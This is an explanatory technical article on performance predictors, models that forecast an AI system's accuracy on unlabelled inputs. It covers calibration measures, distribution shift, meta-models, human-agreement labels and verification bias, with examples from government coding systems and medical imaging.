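# Performance predictors: forecasting where an AI system will be right or wrong on unlabelled inputs

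## What does a performance predictor do?

A performance predictor is a statistical model that forecasts how often, and on which inputs, an AI system will be right, without being given the correct answers for those inputs. Organisations that run AI systems want such forecasts because checking the systems' answers is expensive. Somebody has to read each case, work out the correct answer and compare it with the system's, and few organisations can pay for that beyond a trial period or an occasional sample. The predictor extrapolates from the cases people have checked to the rest.

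The US Census Bureau's coding of jobs is a typical example. Its American Community Survey collects more than two million written answers a year about people's work, and each needs an industry code and an occupation code from official lists. Until the 2012 survey, clerks reviewed all of them. An automatic coder based on logistic regression then took over some of the work. A language model replaced that coder in late 2025, as Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*. The model is a version of Meta's open model Llama that the Bureau's contractors trained on answers clerks had coded in 2024. It attaches a probability to every code. With a threshold of 0.82, its error rate is about 6 percent, the highest the Bureau tolerates in a clerk. Answers below the threshold go to the clerks. The model assigns both codes to the rest without a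 clerk, which covers about 52 percent of all answers, compared with 28 percent under the older coder.

The Bureau needed answers with known codes to calculate that 6 percent error rate. People keep inventing job titles and describing their duties in new ways, so the rate may differ for the answers that now bypass the clerks, and nobody observes that rate directly.

The field calls the coder the *base model*, meaning the AI system whose correctness is in question. An *agreement record* is a past input stored with the base model's output, its confidence, and whether a human judgement matched the output. One record might hold the answer "data scientist, building machine-learning models", the code the model assigned, a probability of 0.91, and a 1 because the clerk chose the same code. Another might hold a vaguer answer, a probability of 0.55 and a 0. The *performance predictor* is a second model,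 fitted to many such records, that takes a new input and estimates the missing 1 or 0. The crudest predictor is the base model's own confidence taken at face value. The record stores a match with a person's judgement, and people differ. Two experts who coded the same injury reports for the Bureau of Labor Statistics agreed about 70 percent of the time, according to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*.

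### One input or a whole batch

A performance predictor can estimate the probability that a system is right on each input, or its accuracy on a whole batch. The estimate for a single input helps people decide how to handle that case. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built such a monitor for a commercial product that detects bleeding in head scans and whose inner workings hospitals cannot see. Five separate networks analyse the same scan, and the share that agree with the product is the monitor's confidence in its finding. When too few agree, the radiologist sets the finding aside and reads the scan as usual. The product made 592 errors on 2,919 scans. At least one network disagreed with the product on 454 of these errors, but all five gave the same wrong answer as the product on the other 138, so the monitor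 gave no warning.

Somebody also has to choose the cut-off. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for its automatic coder, which sorts reports of workplace injuries. The staff tried every cut-off from 0 to 100 percent. At each one, they used the machine's code for cases above the cut-off and the human's code for cases below it, then scored the mixture against cases that a panel of experts had coded. They chose the cut-off with the best overall quality. They also hold back a sample of cases for people to reassess continually, which provides new agreement records.

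A batch forecast covers a whole set of inputs, so it helps engineers decide whether to run the system at all. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) describes its uses. Before deployment, engineers fit a predictor on the labelled test set and run it on a recent window of real traffic, or on traffic from a region that the system does not yet serve. During a gradual release, a poor forecast can trigger a return to the previous version. After release, engineers repeat the forecast periodically, and a drop in predicted accuracy alerts an operator. Arnold and colleagues prefer this to an alarm that monitors only the inputs, which produces many false positives because inputs often change with no loss of accuracy.

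Averaging the predicted probabilities that individual answers are right gives a forecast of accuracy for the whole set. If the probabilities for four inputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75, so the predictor forecasts three right answers out of four but doesn't identify the wrong one. Counting every answer with a probability above 0.5 as right would give a forecast of 100 percent, because it ignores the uncertainty in each probability. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, compared the two methods and got better estimates from averaging.

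Much of this vocabulary comes from work done between 2018 and 2021 by a group at IBM Research that included Elder, Arnold and several of their co-authors. In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) trained a *meta-model*, a model that takes another model's behaviour as its input, to recognise when its base model, an image classifier, was wrong. They wanted to filter out doubtful cases and hand them to a fall-back system or a human expert, so they measured only how well the scores separated right from wrong. In *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020) then used a meta-model, which they called a performance predictor, to estimate accuracy on unlabelled production data. The toolkit *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (2021) includes a ready-made black-box meta-model.

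Arnold and colleagues observed that nearly all research on confidence scoring aimed at filtering a model's predictions, and that people rarely discussed forecasting performance as a way to manage the risk of a running system. They thought the step from filtering to forecasting was "rather straightforward". A year later, Elder and colleagues attributed the neglect to users' distrust of the forecasts. Predictors were often surprisingly accurate on data similar to what the base model had already processed, but hard to rely on for other data.

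### Measuring a forecast

Filtering and forecasting use the same numbers but need them to have different properties, and the field has separate measures for each. Suppose a base model has answered 100 questions and got 70 right.

*Confidence* is a number meant to express how likely an answer is to be right. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of the chosen label. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe this probability as the model's own estimate of its accuracy. For a language model, confidence can be based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, a percentage the model outputs when prompted, or hedging words such as "probably". Suppose 50 of the 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of them are right. The other 50 have a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of them are right.

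*Calibration* means that answers with confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. The answers at 0.6 meet this exactly, since 30 of 50 is 60 percent. The answers at 0.9 do not, since only 80 percent of them are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

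Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and mean confidence. The example gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance level is 0.5. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer here. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs, the lower in 300, and the same in 1,000, so the AUROC is (800 + 500)/2,100, or about 0.62.

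*Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system's answer is used rather than passed to a person or a stronger model. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives 50 percent coverage, with 80 percent accuracy on the accepted half. A perfect ordering would do much better. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) states that a model with 70 percent accuracy overall could reach 100 percent on the accepted answers up to a coverage of 70 percent. Beyond that, some accepted answers must be wrong, and at 80 percent coverage the best possible accuracy is 70/80, or 87.5 percent. In practice, coverage can rise a lot as an organisation gains trust in its model. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the injury coder assigned 26 percent of occupation codes for 2014 and roughly 85 percent of all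 codes by 2019.

*Estimation error* is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and true accuracy on a batch. In the example, the mean confidence gives an estimate of 75 percent and the true accuracy is 70 percent, so the estimation error is 5 points. Taskazan and colleagues report their results this way, and *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) still uses estimation error as the quantity to minimise.

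Now keep the same 100 answers and change only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE (ten equal bins) | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Estimation error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half, 0.6 for half, as above | 0.05 | 0.62 | 80% | 5 points |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 70% (a random half) | 0 points |
| 0.99 for each right answer, 0.98 for each wrong one | 0.287 | 1.00 | 100% | 28.7 points |

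The predictor in the second row is perfectly calibrated and gives the exact batch accuracy, but it is useless for choosing which answers a person should check. The predictor in the third row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but if you read its scores as probabilities, you would expect almost 99 percent accuracy from a system that achieves 70 percent.

These examples are contrived extremes, but in real systems too, one property can improve without the other. Rabanser and Papernot point out that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted answers at a given coverage unchanged. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and it can reorder inputs slightly. In their tests on the image collection CIFAR-100, it consistently lowered ECE but left the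 distance to the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which does reorder the inputs, reduced that distance the most. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 language models on a hard multiple-choice exam. When they derived confidence from hedging words, the models' ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated. Those models are now old, but both properties would still need to be measured in stronger models, because the table's arithmetic holds at any accuracy below 100 percent.

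The value of ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the third row, separate bins for 0.98 and 0.99 would raise it from 0.287 to 0.301. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no procedure can estimate the true calibration error with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data. A batch estimate can also be accurate when the ECE is poor. If 80 percent of the answers at 0.9 and 70 percent of those at 0.6 were right, each half would be off by 10 points, in opposite directions. The ECE would be 0.1, but the mean confidence and the true accuracy would both be 75 percent. On any batch, the estimation error of the mean confidence is never larger than the binned ECE, and cancellation often makes it smaller. An accurate batch estimate is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities for single inputs are reliable.

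### How new inputs can differ from old ones

All these numbers come from inputs with known answers, the *source data*. The forecast concerns new inputs without labels, the *target data*. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. Because no method can cope with every shift, researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Here $x$ denotes an input and $y$ its correct label.

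Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but $P(y\mid x)$, the right label for a given input, does not. For example, until 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected details only on injuries that kept people away from work. From the 2021 survey, it added cases where the worker stayed on with restricted or different duties. The coder began to receive new kinds of reports, but the correct code for any given report stayed the same.

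*Label shift* is a change in how common each label is, $P(y)$, while the inputs that belong to each label look the same. At Fang and colleagues' hospital, about 30 percent of head scans from the emergency department show bleeding, against about 5 percent from outpatients. If a hospital moves the product from one department to the other, the frequency of bleeds changes, but bleeds look roughly the same.

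In *concept shift*, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new version of its injury classification with the 2023 survey. Slides from before and after the change use the same sample report, in which a sanitation worker slips on a wet floor and fractures an arm. The code for the fracture is 111 in Measure's older slides and 124 in Oh's slides from October 2024.

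Actual events seldom fit only one definition of shift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 10,800 respiratory illnesses reported by private employers in 2019 and 428,700 in 2020, a rise from about 8 percent of all reported illnesses to 79 percent. This was a very large label shift, but the inputs within the label also changed, because the reports contained a word, "covid", that was absent from the automated coder's training data. The Bureau had people code every 2020 case that mentioned "covid" or "corona".

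## How is a predictor trained on past agreement records?

Any case that a person has coded can become an agreement record. For instance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could have run its automatic coder on its hand-coded covid cases and stored the outputs beside the human codes. The steps for fitting a performance predictor to such records are much the same whatever the base model does.

Researchers first run the base model on labelled cases that were not used to train it. They replace each human label with a 1 if the model's output matches it and a 0 if it doesn't, so the new task has only two outcomes, though the original may have had hundreds of possible codes. They then choose features that might be related to error, such as the base model's confidence, and fit a classifier that estimates the probability of a 1. They calibrate those probabilities on separate records that were not used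 for fitting. For a new batch, they average the probabilities to estimate how often the base model's outputs would match human labels.

Relabelling is simple when the output is a code from a list, but free text needs a rule for what counts as a match. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, automatically graded a language model's answers to reading-comprehension questions, counting an answer as right if it contained a reference answer or scored at least 0.8 against one on F1, a measure of shared words. Their training questions had one reference answer each and their test questions had several, so an answer could count as wrong in training but right in the test. This was one reason their predictors' probabilities were too low.

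### The binning predictor

The simplest design uses one feature, the base model's confidence. Taskazan and colleagues divide the range of confidence into bands of equal width and record the share of past outputs in each band that were right. For a new input, the predictor looks up the share for the band that contains the base model's confidence.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 past cases and a new batch of 1,000 unlabelled ones. This example uses uneven bands for brevity.

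| Confidence | Past cases | Matches | Past agreement | New cases | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 570 | 95% | 400 | 380 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 240 | 80% | 400 | 320 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 200 | 110 |
| All | 1,000 | 865 | 86.5% | 1,000 | 810 |

If $m_b$ of the $m$ new inputs fall into band $b$, and past agreement in that band was $a_b$, the forecast is

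$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=\sum_{b}\frac{m_b}{m}\,a_b=0.4\times0.95+0.4\times0.80+0.2\times0.55=0.81$$

The forecast is 81 percent, 5.5 percentage points below past agreement. The whole difference comes from the new batch's different mix of confidence levels, because the predictor keeps agreement within each confidence band fixed at its past rate.

The lookup also calibrates the base model. If the base model gave every case in the top band a confidence of 0.99, the predictor would still return 0.95. Taskazan and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which in effect sets the bands from the data by fitting a rising step function. They found no significant difference in quality and kept the fixed bands.

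Agreement rates are less certain in bands with few records. The standard error of the agreement rate $a_b$ in a band with $n_b$ records is $\sqrt{a_b(1-a_b)/n_b}$, which is 0.9 percentage points for the top band, 2.3 for the middle one and 5.0 for the lowest. The lowest band, whose estimate is the least certain, has twice as many cases in the new batch as in the old one. Elder and colleagues used this formula as one starting point for calculating an interval around the forecast.

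Binning is less useful for choosing which cases a person should check, since all 400 new cases in the top band get the same score. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this purpose because it discards the order within each band.

### What input features add

Even when its confidence is high, a base model can be wrong much more often on some kinds of input than on others. Suppose 60 of the 600 past cases with confidence above 0.9 were reports from warehouses, and the base model got only 42 of them right, or 70 percent. It got 528 of the other 540 right, about 98 percent. The binning predictor returns 95 percent for both groups. A predictor that also takes the type of workplace as a feature can return 70 percent for the warehouse reports and 98 percent for the rest.

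If 100 of the new batch's 400 high-confidence cases are warehouse reports, this predictor forecasts 363 matches in the top band instead of 380. Its forecast for the whole batch is about 79 percent instead of 81. It also gives a supervisor a reason to send those 100 reports to a clerk.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when a second model can improve on a classifier's own confidence. The classifier gives a probability $p$ that a label is 1 rather than 0, and the second model forecasts the squared gap between $p$ and the true label. The classifier's probability already implies a forecast of $p(1-p)$, which is the expected squared gap if the label is 1 with probability $p$. At $p=0.9$ this is 0.09. But if the label is 1 only 70 percent of the time in a subgroup that the classifier gives $p=0.9$, the actual average there is 0.7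 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. A second model that can identify the subgroup will forecast 0.25 there and beat the implied forecast.

They also proved the converse, that if a second model beats the implied forecast by a clear margin, its forecasts reveal a set of inputs on which the classifier's probabilities are miscalibrated. The sets it can find depend on its features. With only the classifier's probability, it can find miscalibration at particular confidence levels, as the binning predictor does. With the inputs as well, it can find miscalibrated subgroups such as the warehouse reports. Adding the classifier's internal activations lets it find still more, particularly when the second model is too simple to compute anything similar from the inputs.

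Gollakota and colleagues tested this on two datasets of bank customers, one about credit-card default and one about marketing calls. They fitted four kinds of second model to six kinds of classifier. The second models helped most where the classifier was worst calibrated on some subgroup. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated, the gain was negligible even within subgroups.

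A predictor that clearly beats the base model's confidence is therefore evidence of a fault in the base model that its developers could repair. An organisation that buys a finished product can't make the repair, but it may have information that the developers lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an X-ray model and holds its patients' medical histories. The model might be well calibrated on every group its developers could define from the images but miscalibrated for patients with a certain history.

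### A black-box meta-model

A black-box meta-model uses the base model's outputs but not its internals. Elder and colleagues built one for tabular data that uses twelve features computed for each input.

Four of them come from the base model's outputs:

- the probability of the chosen class
- the gap between that probability and the next highest
- the entropy of all the class probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly
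- how common the chosen class is in the test set, since a base model has had little practice on rare classes

Six more features come from three *proxy models* (a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine), which the researchers trained for the base model's task on the same training data. Each proxy contributes its highest class probability and the gap between that and the second highest. An input that is hard for all three proxies is probably hard for the base model too. The last two features measure how far the input lies from typical training data.

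The meta-model combines two classifiers. Logistic regression adds up the features with fitted weights and converts the sum to a probability, so increasing a feature always moves the estimate in the same direction. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It can represent combinations of features, such as when high confidence is unreliable only for rare classes. Elder and colleagues tried twenty random settings when fitting each model.

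They held out 20 percent of the records to calibrate the result with isotonic regression. To allow for small samples, they replaced the targets of 1 and 0 with $(n_++1)/(n_++2)$ for right outputs and $1/(n_-+2)$ for wrong ones, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong outputs among the calibration records. In the example of 1,000 past cases, the 200 calibration records would contain about 173 right outputs and 27 wrong ones, so the targets would be 0.994 and 0.034.

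Elder and colleagues compared this meta-model with the binning predictor on fifteen tabular datasets. They varied how much the mix of inputs differed between the old data and the new batch, from no change to no overlap. Across this range, the meta-model's average estimation error was 3.84 points, against 4.38 for binning, and its AUROC was 0.79, against 0.73. A variant with a different form of boosting was better than binning at sorting single cases, with an AUROC of 0.77, but worse at forecasting batches, with an estimation error of 4.70 points.

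Computing the proxies requires the base model's training data, which customers of closed products seldom have. Other designs do not require this data. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a meta-model for a system that detects attacks on computer networks. The meta-model's features are the original inputs and features derived from the base model. *MetaErr* (2026) uses only the input, so the base model does not have to run on each new case.

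### A white-box meta-model

Engineers who can see inside the base model can use its intermediate results as features. Chen and colleagues did this in 2018 with an image classifier, a neural network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Such a network transforms an image in a sequence of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers.

To each layer they attached a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from that layer's numbers alone. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the output of layer $i$, its probe computes

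$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i=\text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}_i\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{b}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{W}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ are fitted weights and softmax is the function that converts raw scores to probabilities. The researchers left the base model unchanged while they fitted the probes. Seventeen probes with ten classes each gave 170 numbers per image. They arranged these so that the base model's first choice always came first, its second choice next, and so on. A logistic regression or a gradient boosting machine then predicted from the 170 numbers whether the base model was right.

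The idea is that the base model is more likely to be right about an image when most of its layers assign the image to the same class than when they disagree. Chen and colleagues tested this twice, once with clean labels and once after replacing 30 percent of the training labels for both the base model and the meta-model with random wrong ones. The test labels stayed clean. The noise reduced the base model's accuracy from 90.4 to 77.4 percent.

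| Score | AUROC, clean labels | AUROC, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen class | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Meta-model on final probabilities, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Meta-model on final probabilities, boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Meta-model on all probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Meta-model on all probes, boosting | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, no method beat plain confidence, and the logistic regression on all the probes was worse. With noisy labels, the white-box meta-model was far better than plain confidence. When each method's threshold was set to accept 70 percent of the right answers, 95 percent of the answers accepted by the meta-model were right, compared with 87 percent for plain confidence.

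The researchers also measured which features the boosting machine relied on. With clean labels, it used mainly the top two class scores in the last layer. With noisy labels, it almost ignored the last layer and used layers 12 to 16. The researchers suggest that training on wrong labels distorts the last layer most directly and leaves more usable information in the layers before it. This would explain why the probes added nothing when the labels were clean. Human labels also contain mistakes, but seldom random ones at a rate of 30 percent.

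### Common failures in training

**The records may contain too few errors.** The predictor has to learn from the base model's errors, and a good base model makes few. The 1,000 past cases in the example contain 135 errors, of which only 30 are in the top band. A base model with 99 percent accuracy would need 13,500 checked cases to produce 135 errors. The shortage is worse for rare kinds of input. Of the 88,086 questions in Alves and Vermeersch's training data, only 653 came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Their best predictor had an AUROC of 0.88 overall but 0.62 on the 164 TruthfulQA questions in the test. With so few test questions, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.53 to 0.70.

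When errors are scarce, engineers often give each one more weight in the fitting. This helps the classifier detect errors but distorts its probabilities. If right and wrong outputs carry equal total weight in the example, the predicted odds of being right shrink by a factor of 865/135, about 6.4, and a case with an 86.5 percent chance of being right is scored at 50 percent. Alves and Vermeersch used weights of this kind, and their best predictor had an ECE of 0.22. Its scores were too low across the range, so a batch forecast made from them would have been roughly 22 points below the true accuracy. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, cut the ECE to 0.006 without changing the scores' order.

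Agreement records need to come from examples the model wasn't trained on. A model is usually more accurate and more confident on its training examples, so records made from them would contain too few errors, and the predictor would overestimate the model's accuracy. The Census Bureau's language model was trained on answers that clerks coded in 2024, so the Bureau can't use those answers as agreement records. Holding data back for these records can lower the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained their base model on 30,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, and it reached 90.4 percent accuracy, compared with 92.5 percent for the standard version. For language models, even a deliberate split may not be enough. Alves and Vermeersch warn that their base model's original training data may have included both of their public question collections.

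Leakage can also occur when engineers choose a threshold. Alves and Vermeersch set thresholds on nine tenths of their test records and checked them on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. For their weakest predictor, a threshold chosen to give 97 percent accuracy gave 94.2 percent on the records left out, almost twice the intended error rate.

When a supplier updates the base model, the stored agreement records still describe the old version's errors. The human labels usually remain valid, so engineers can run the new version on the old inputs and compare its outputs with those labels, provided that the supplier didn't train the new version on those inputs. This works only if the records include the right answer, because a record that the old output was wrong doesn't show whether a different output is right. A white-box meta-model needs refitting after any retraining of the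 base model, because the network's internal values no longer have the same meaning.

### Learned predictors against plain confidence

A learned predictor needs labels, engineering time and maintenance, so it should outperform the score that the base model already produces. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the highest softmax probability as the score that any new method for detecting errors should beat. It also warned that this number is misleading when read as the probability of being right.

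Early results on learned predictors were mixed. Chen and colleagues found a gain only with noisy labels. Taskazan and colleagues reported that binning did as well as more complex meta-models in their first trials, though they gave no figures. A year later, members of the same group found an advantage for the twelve-feature meta-model. Its proxies and distance measures add information that confidence lacks, and the group's tests included large changes in the inputs, where that information is more likely to matter.

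*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest negative result. It compared plain confidence with published alternatives on six image collections, with and without changes in the inputs, and no alternative beat plain confidence in every setting. One alternative, ConfidNet, is a learned predictor attached to a classifier and trained to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The table shows the results on unshifted images for the smaller of the two types of network tested. Each number is the count of errors per 1,000 accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

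| Image collection | Plain confidence | ConfidNet | Confidence averaged over 50 dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 |
| BREEDS (everyday objects and animals) | 8.19 | 8.30 | 7.79 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 |

ConfidNet halved the errors on the tissue samples, where results varied a lot between training runs, and more than doubled them on the wild animals. It made little difference on the other four collections. The method in the last column needs no agreement records. It averages the confidence over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off (*dropout*), and it beat plain confidence on all six collections. Part of that gain came from better accuracy rather than better detection of errors.

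Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can make plain confidence a worse predictor. When a classifier's raw score is very high, the softmax probability rounds to exactly 1, so these cases can no longer be ranked. For a large and accurate network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of plain confidence was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. A learned predictor could therefore appear nine points better than plain confidence because of rounding alone.

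These tests cover image classifiers, whose softmax probabilities come from training on the task itself. A language model assigns probabilities to words, and a right answer can be worded in many ways, so a trained predictor has more room to improve on them. In a recent comparison, Alves and Vermeersch used a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which is small by current standards. Their baseline was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Their white-box predictor was a logistic regression on the model's last-layer activations. Three black-box meta-models used only the text of the passage, question and answer, which an encoder converted to numbers.

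The white-box predictor had an AUROC of 0.88, while all three black-box meta-models had 0.80, the same as the baseline. The difference was larger in the share of answers the system could accept while keeping them 95 percent accurate, which was 62 percent with the white-box predictor, 9 to 23 percent with the black-box meta-models and 15 percent with the baseline. When the baseline's average included the formatting and explanatory text around the answer, its AUROC fell to 0.64, well below all the learned predictors.

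None of the black-box meta-models used the word probabilities as features, so the tie means that the text alone is about as informative as the probabilities alone. It doesn't show how well a predictor with both would do. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), even a logistic regression on simple surface features, such as counts of hedging words, matched or beat the language model's own confidence on three of six benchmarks.

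## What changes when the standard is agreement with people?

Each 1 or 0 in the agreement records depends on two judgements, the model's and a person's, and either can be wrong. A predictor fitted to these records forecasts how often people will agree with the model, which can be higher or lower than how often the model is right.

Consider a yes-or-no task on which the model is right in a fraction $a$ of cases and the person in a fraction $h$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

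$$ah+(1-a)(1-h)$$

If a model and a person each answer 90 percent of two-choice questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 percent, of them. A predictor could forecast agreement perfectly and still underrate the model's accuracy by 8 points, because the person's mistakes count against the model.

Errors are often not independent, because a misleading case can lead both the model and the person to a wrong answer. If both are wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases, they agree in a fraction $a+h-1+2e$, which is $0.8+2e$ in this example. Agreement is 90 percent if the model is also wrong on half of the cases the person gets wrong, and 100 percent if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Agreement overstates the model's accuracy whenever the model shares more than half of the person's errors. On tasks with many possible answers, shared errors raise agreement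 only if both give the same wrong answer.

Dental X-rays show how much agreement with people can overstate a model's accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In a study that checked images against tissue from cadavers, people found 27 percent of the diseased roots on a single digital X-ray and 89 percent on a three-dimensional scan. Yet in 34 of the 44 AI studies reviewed, the labels came from people reading the same image as the model, or had no clear origin. When people can't see a lesion on an X-ray, their labels leave it out, and the model isn't marked wrong for missing it. One commercial product family detected 92.3 percent of lesions when the standard was a consensus reading of the same images, and 47.9 percent when it was a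 blinded reading of three-dimensional scans, though the two evaluations may differ in other ways.

If the human error rate is known and errors are independent, the formula can be solved for the model's accuracy:

$$a=\frac{\text{agreement}+h-1}{2h-1}$$

With $h=0.9$, the formula converts an agreement rate of 82 percent to an accuracy of 90 percent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a more general correction, with separate rates for people who accept wrong answers and people who reject right ones. It also assumes that the model and people make errors independently, which agreement records can't confirm. If the model and the person in the example share half their errors, they agree 90 percent of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100 percent instead of 90 percent.

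### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People also disagree where no answer is clearly right, which limits how often any model can agree with them. If a fraction $q(x)$ of people choose the most popular label for input $x$, the best a model can do is choose that label every time. Its agreement with a randomly chosen person is then the average of $q(x)$ over all inputs.

Suppose everybody agrees on 60 of 100 inputs and people split 70 to 30 on the other 40. A model can match a randomly chosen person's answer at most 88 percent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7). Two randomly chosen people agree only 83 percent of the time, because either of them may hold the minority view. Researchers often call agreement between people the human ceiling, but a model that gives the majority's answer can exceed it.

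In two papers, a model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which of 17 kinds of error appeared in transcripts of AI agents. They agreed on 86.8 percent of these yes-or-no decisions, and the model GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them on 88.0 percent. These percentages look high partly because most kinds of error are absent from most transcripts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.47 between the two people and 0.54 between the model and a person. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge, a model that grades other models' outputs, rated 168 images. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses averaged 0.53 between pairs of people and ranged from 0.53 to 0.58 between the judge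 and each person. It was 0.73 between the judge and the majority, higher than for any pair of people.

Estimating the ceiling takes many annotators per case. If people are evenly split between two labels and only three of them label the input, at least two must agree, so the majority label gets 75 percent of the votes on average, even though its true share is 50 percent. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same kind of small-sample error in entropy, another measure of disagreement.

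A forecast of 60 percent agreement with people may mean that the model is unreliable on a case or that people are divided about it. Both are often true of the same case. One more reviewer can't settle a case that divides people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four datasets, and disagreement among the humans was the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with them. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27 percent of the cases where two AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. Disagreement between the judges is therefore a useful feature for a predictor. Their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because they shared about two-thirds of their errors.

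### Records of selected cases

Organisations rarely choose at random which outputs people check. At the Census Bureau, clerks code the answers on which the language model has low confidence, so their routine work produces no human codes for the other answers.

Suppose a model gives 800 outputs with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. People check all 200 low-confidence outputs and agree with 140. They also check a random 40 of the high-confidence outputs and agree with 38. Agreement across the 240 checked outputs is 74 percent. But each checked high-confidence output stands for 20 outputs, so the correct estimate is (38 × 20 + 140)/1,000, or 90 percent. In general, the correct weight for each record is one over the probability that somebody would check such a case. A predictor that doesn't use confidence as a feature needs these weights, but a binning predictor doesn't need them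 here because it estimates agreement separately at each level of confidence.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) sets out when such a correction works. Every kind of case must have some chance of being checked. If nobody checks high-confidence outputs, the predictor has to extrapolate from low-confidence ones, and weighting can't replace the missing records. Among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to check must also be unrelated to the outcome. If clerks check mainly the high-confidence answers that look odd, those records will contain too many errors, and the predictor will underestimate the model's accuracy. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether this condition holds.

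Medical researchers call the problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the result is above a certain level, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about cancers in men with lower results. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) look too low.

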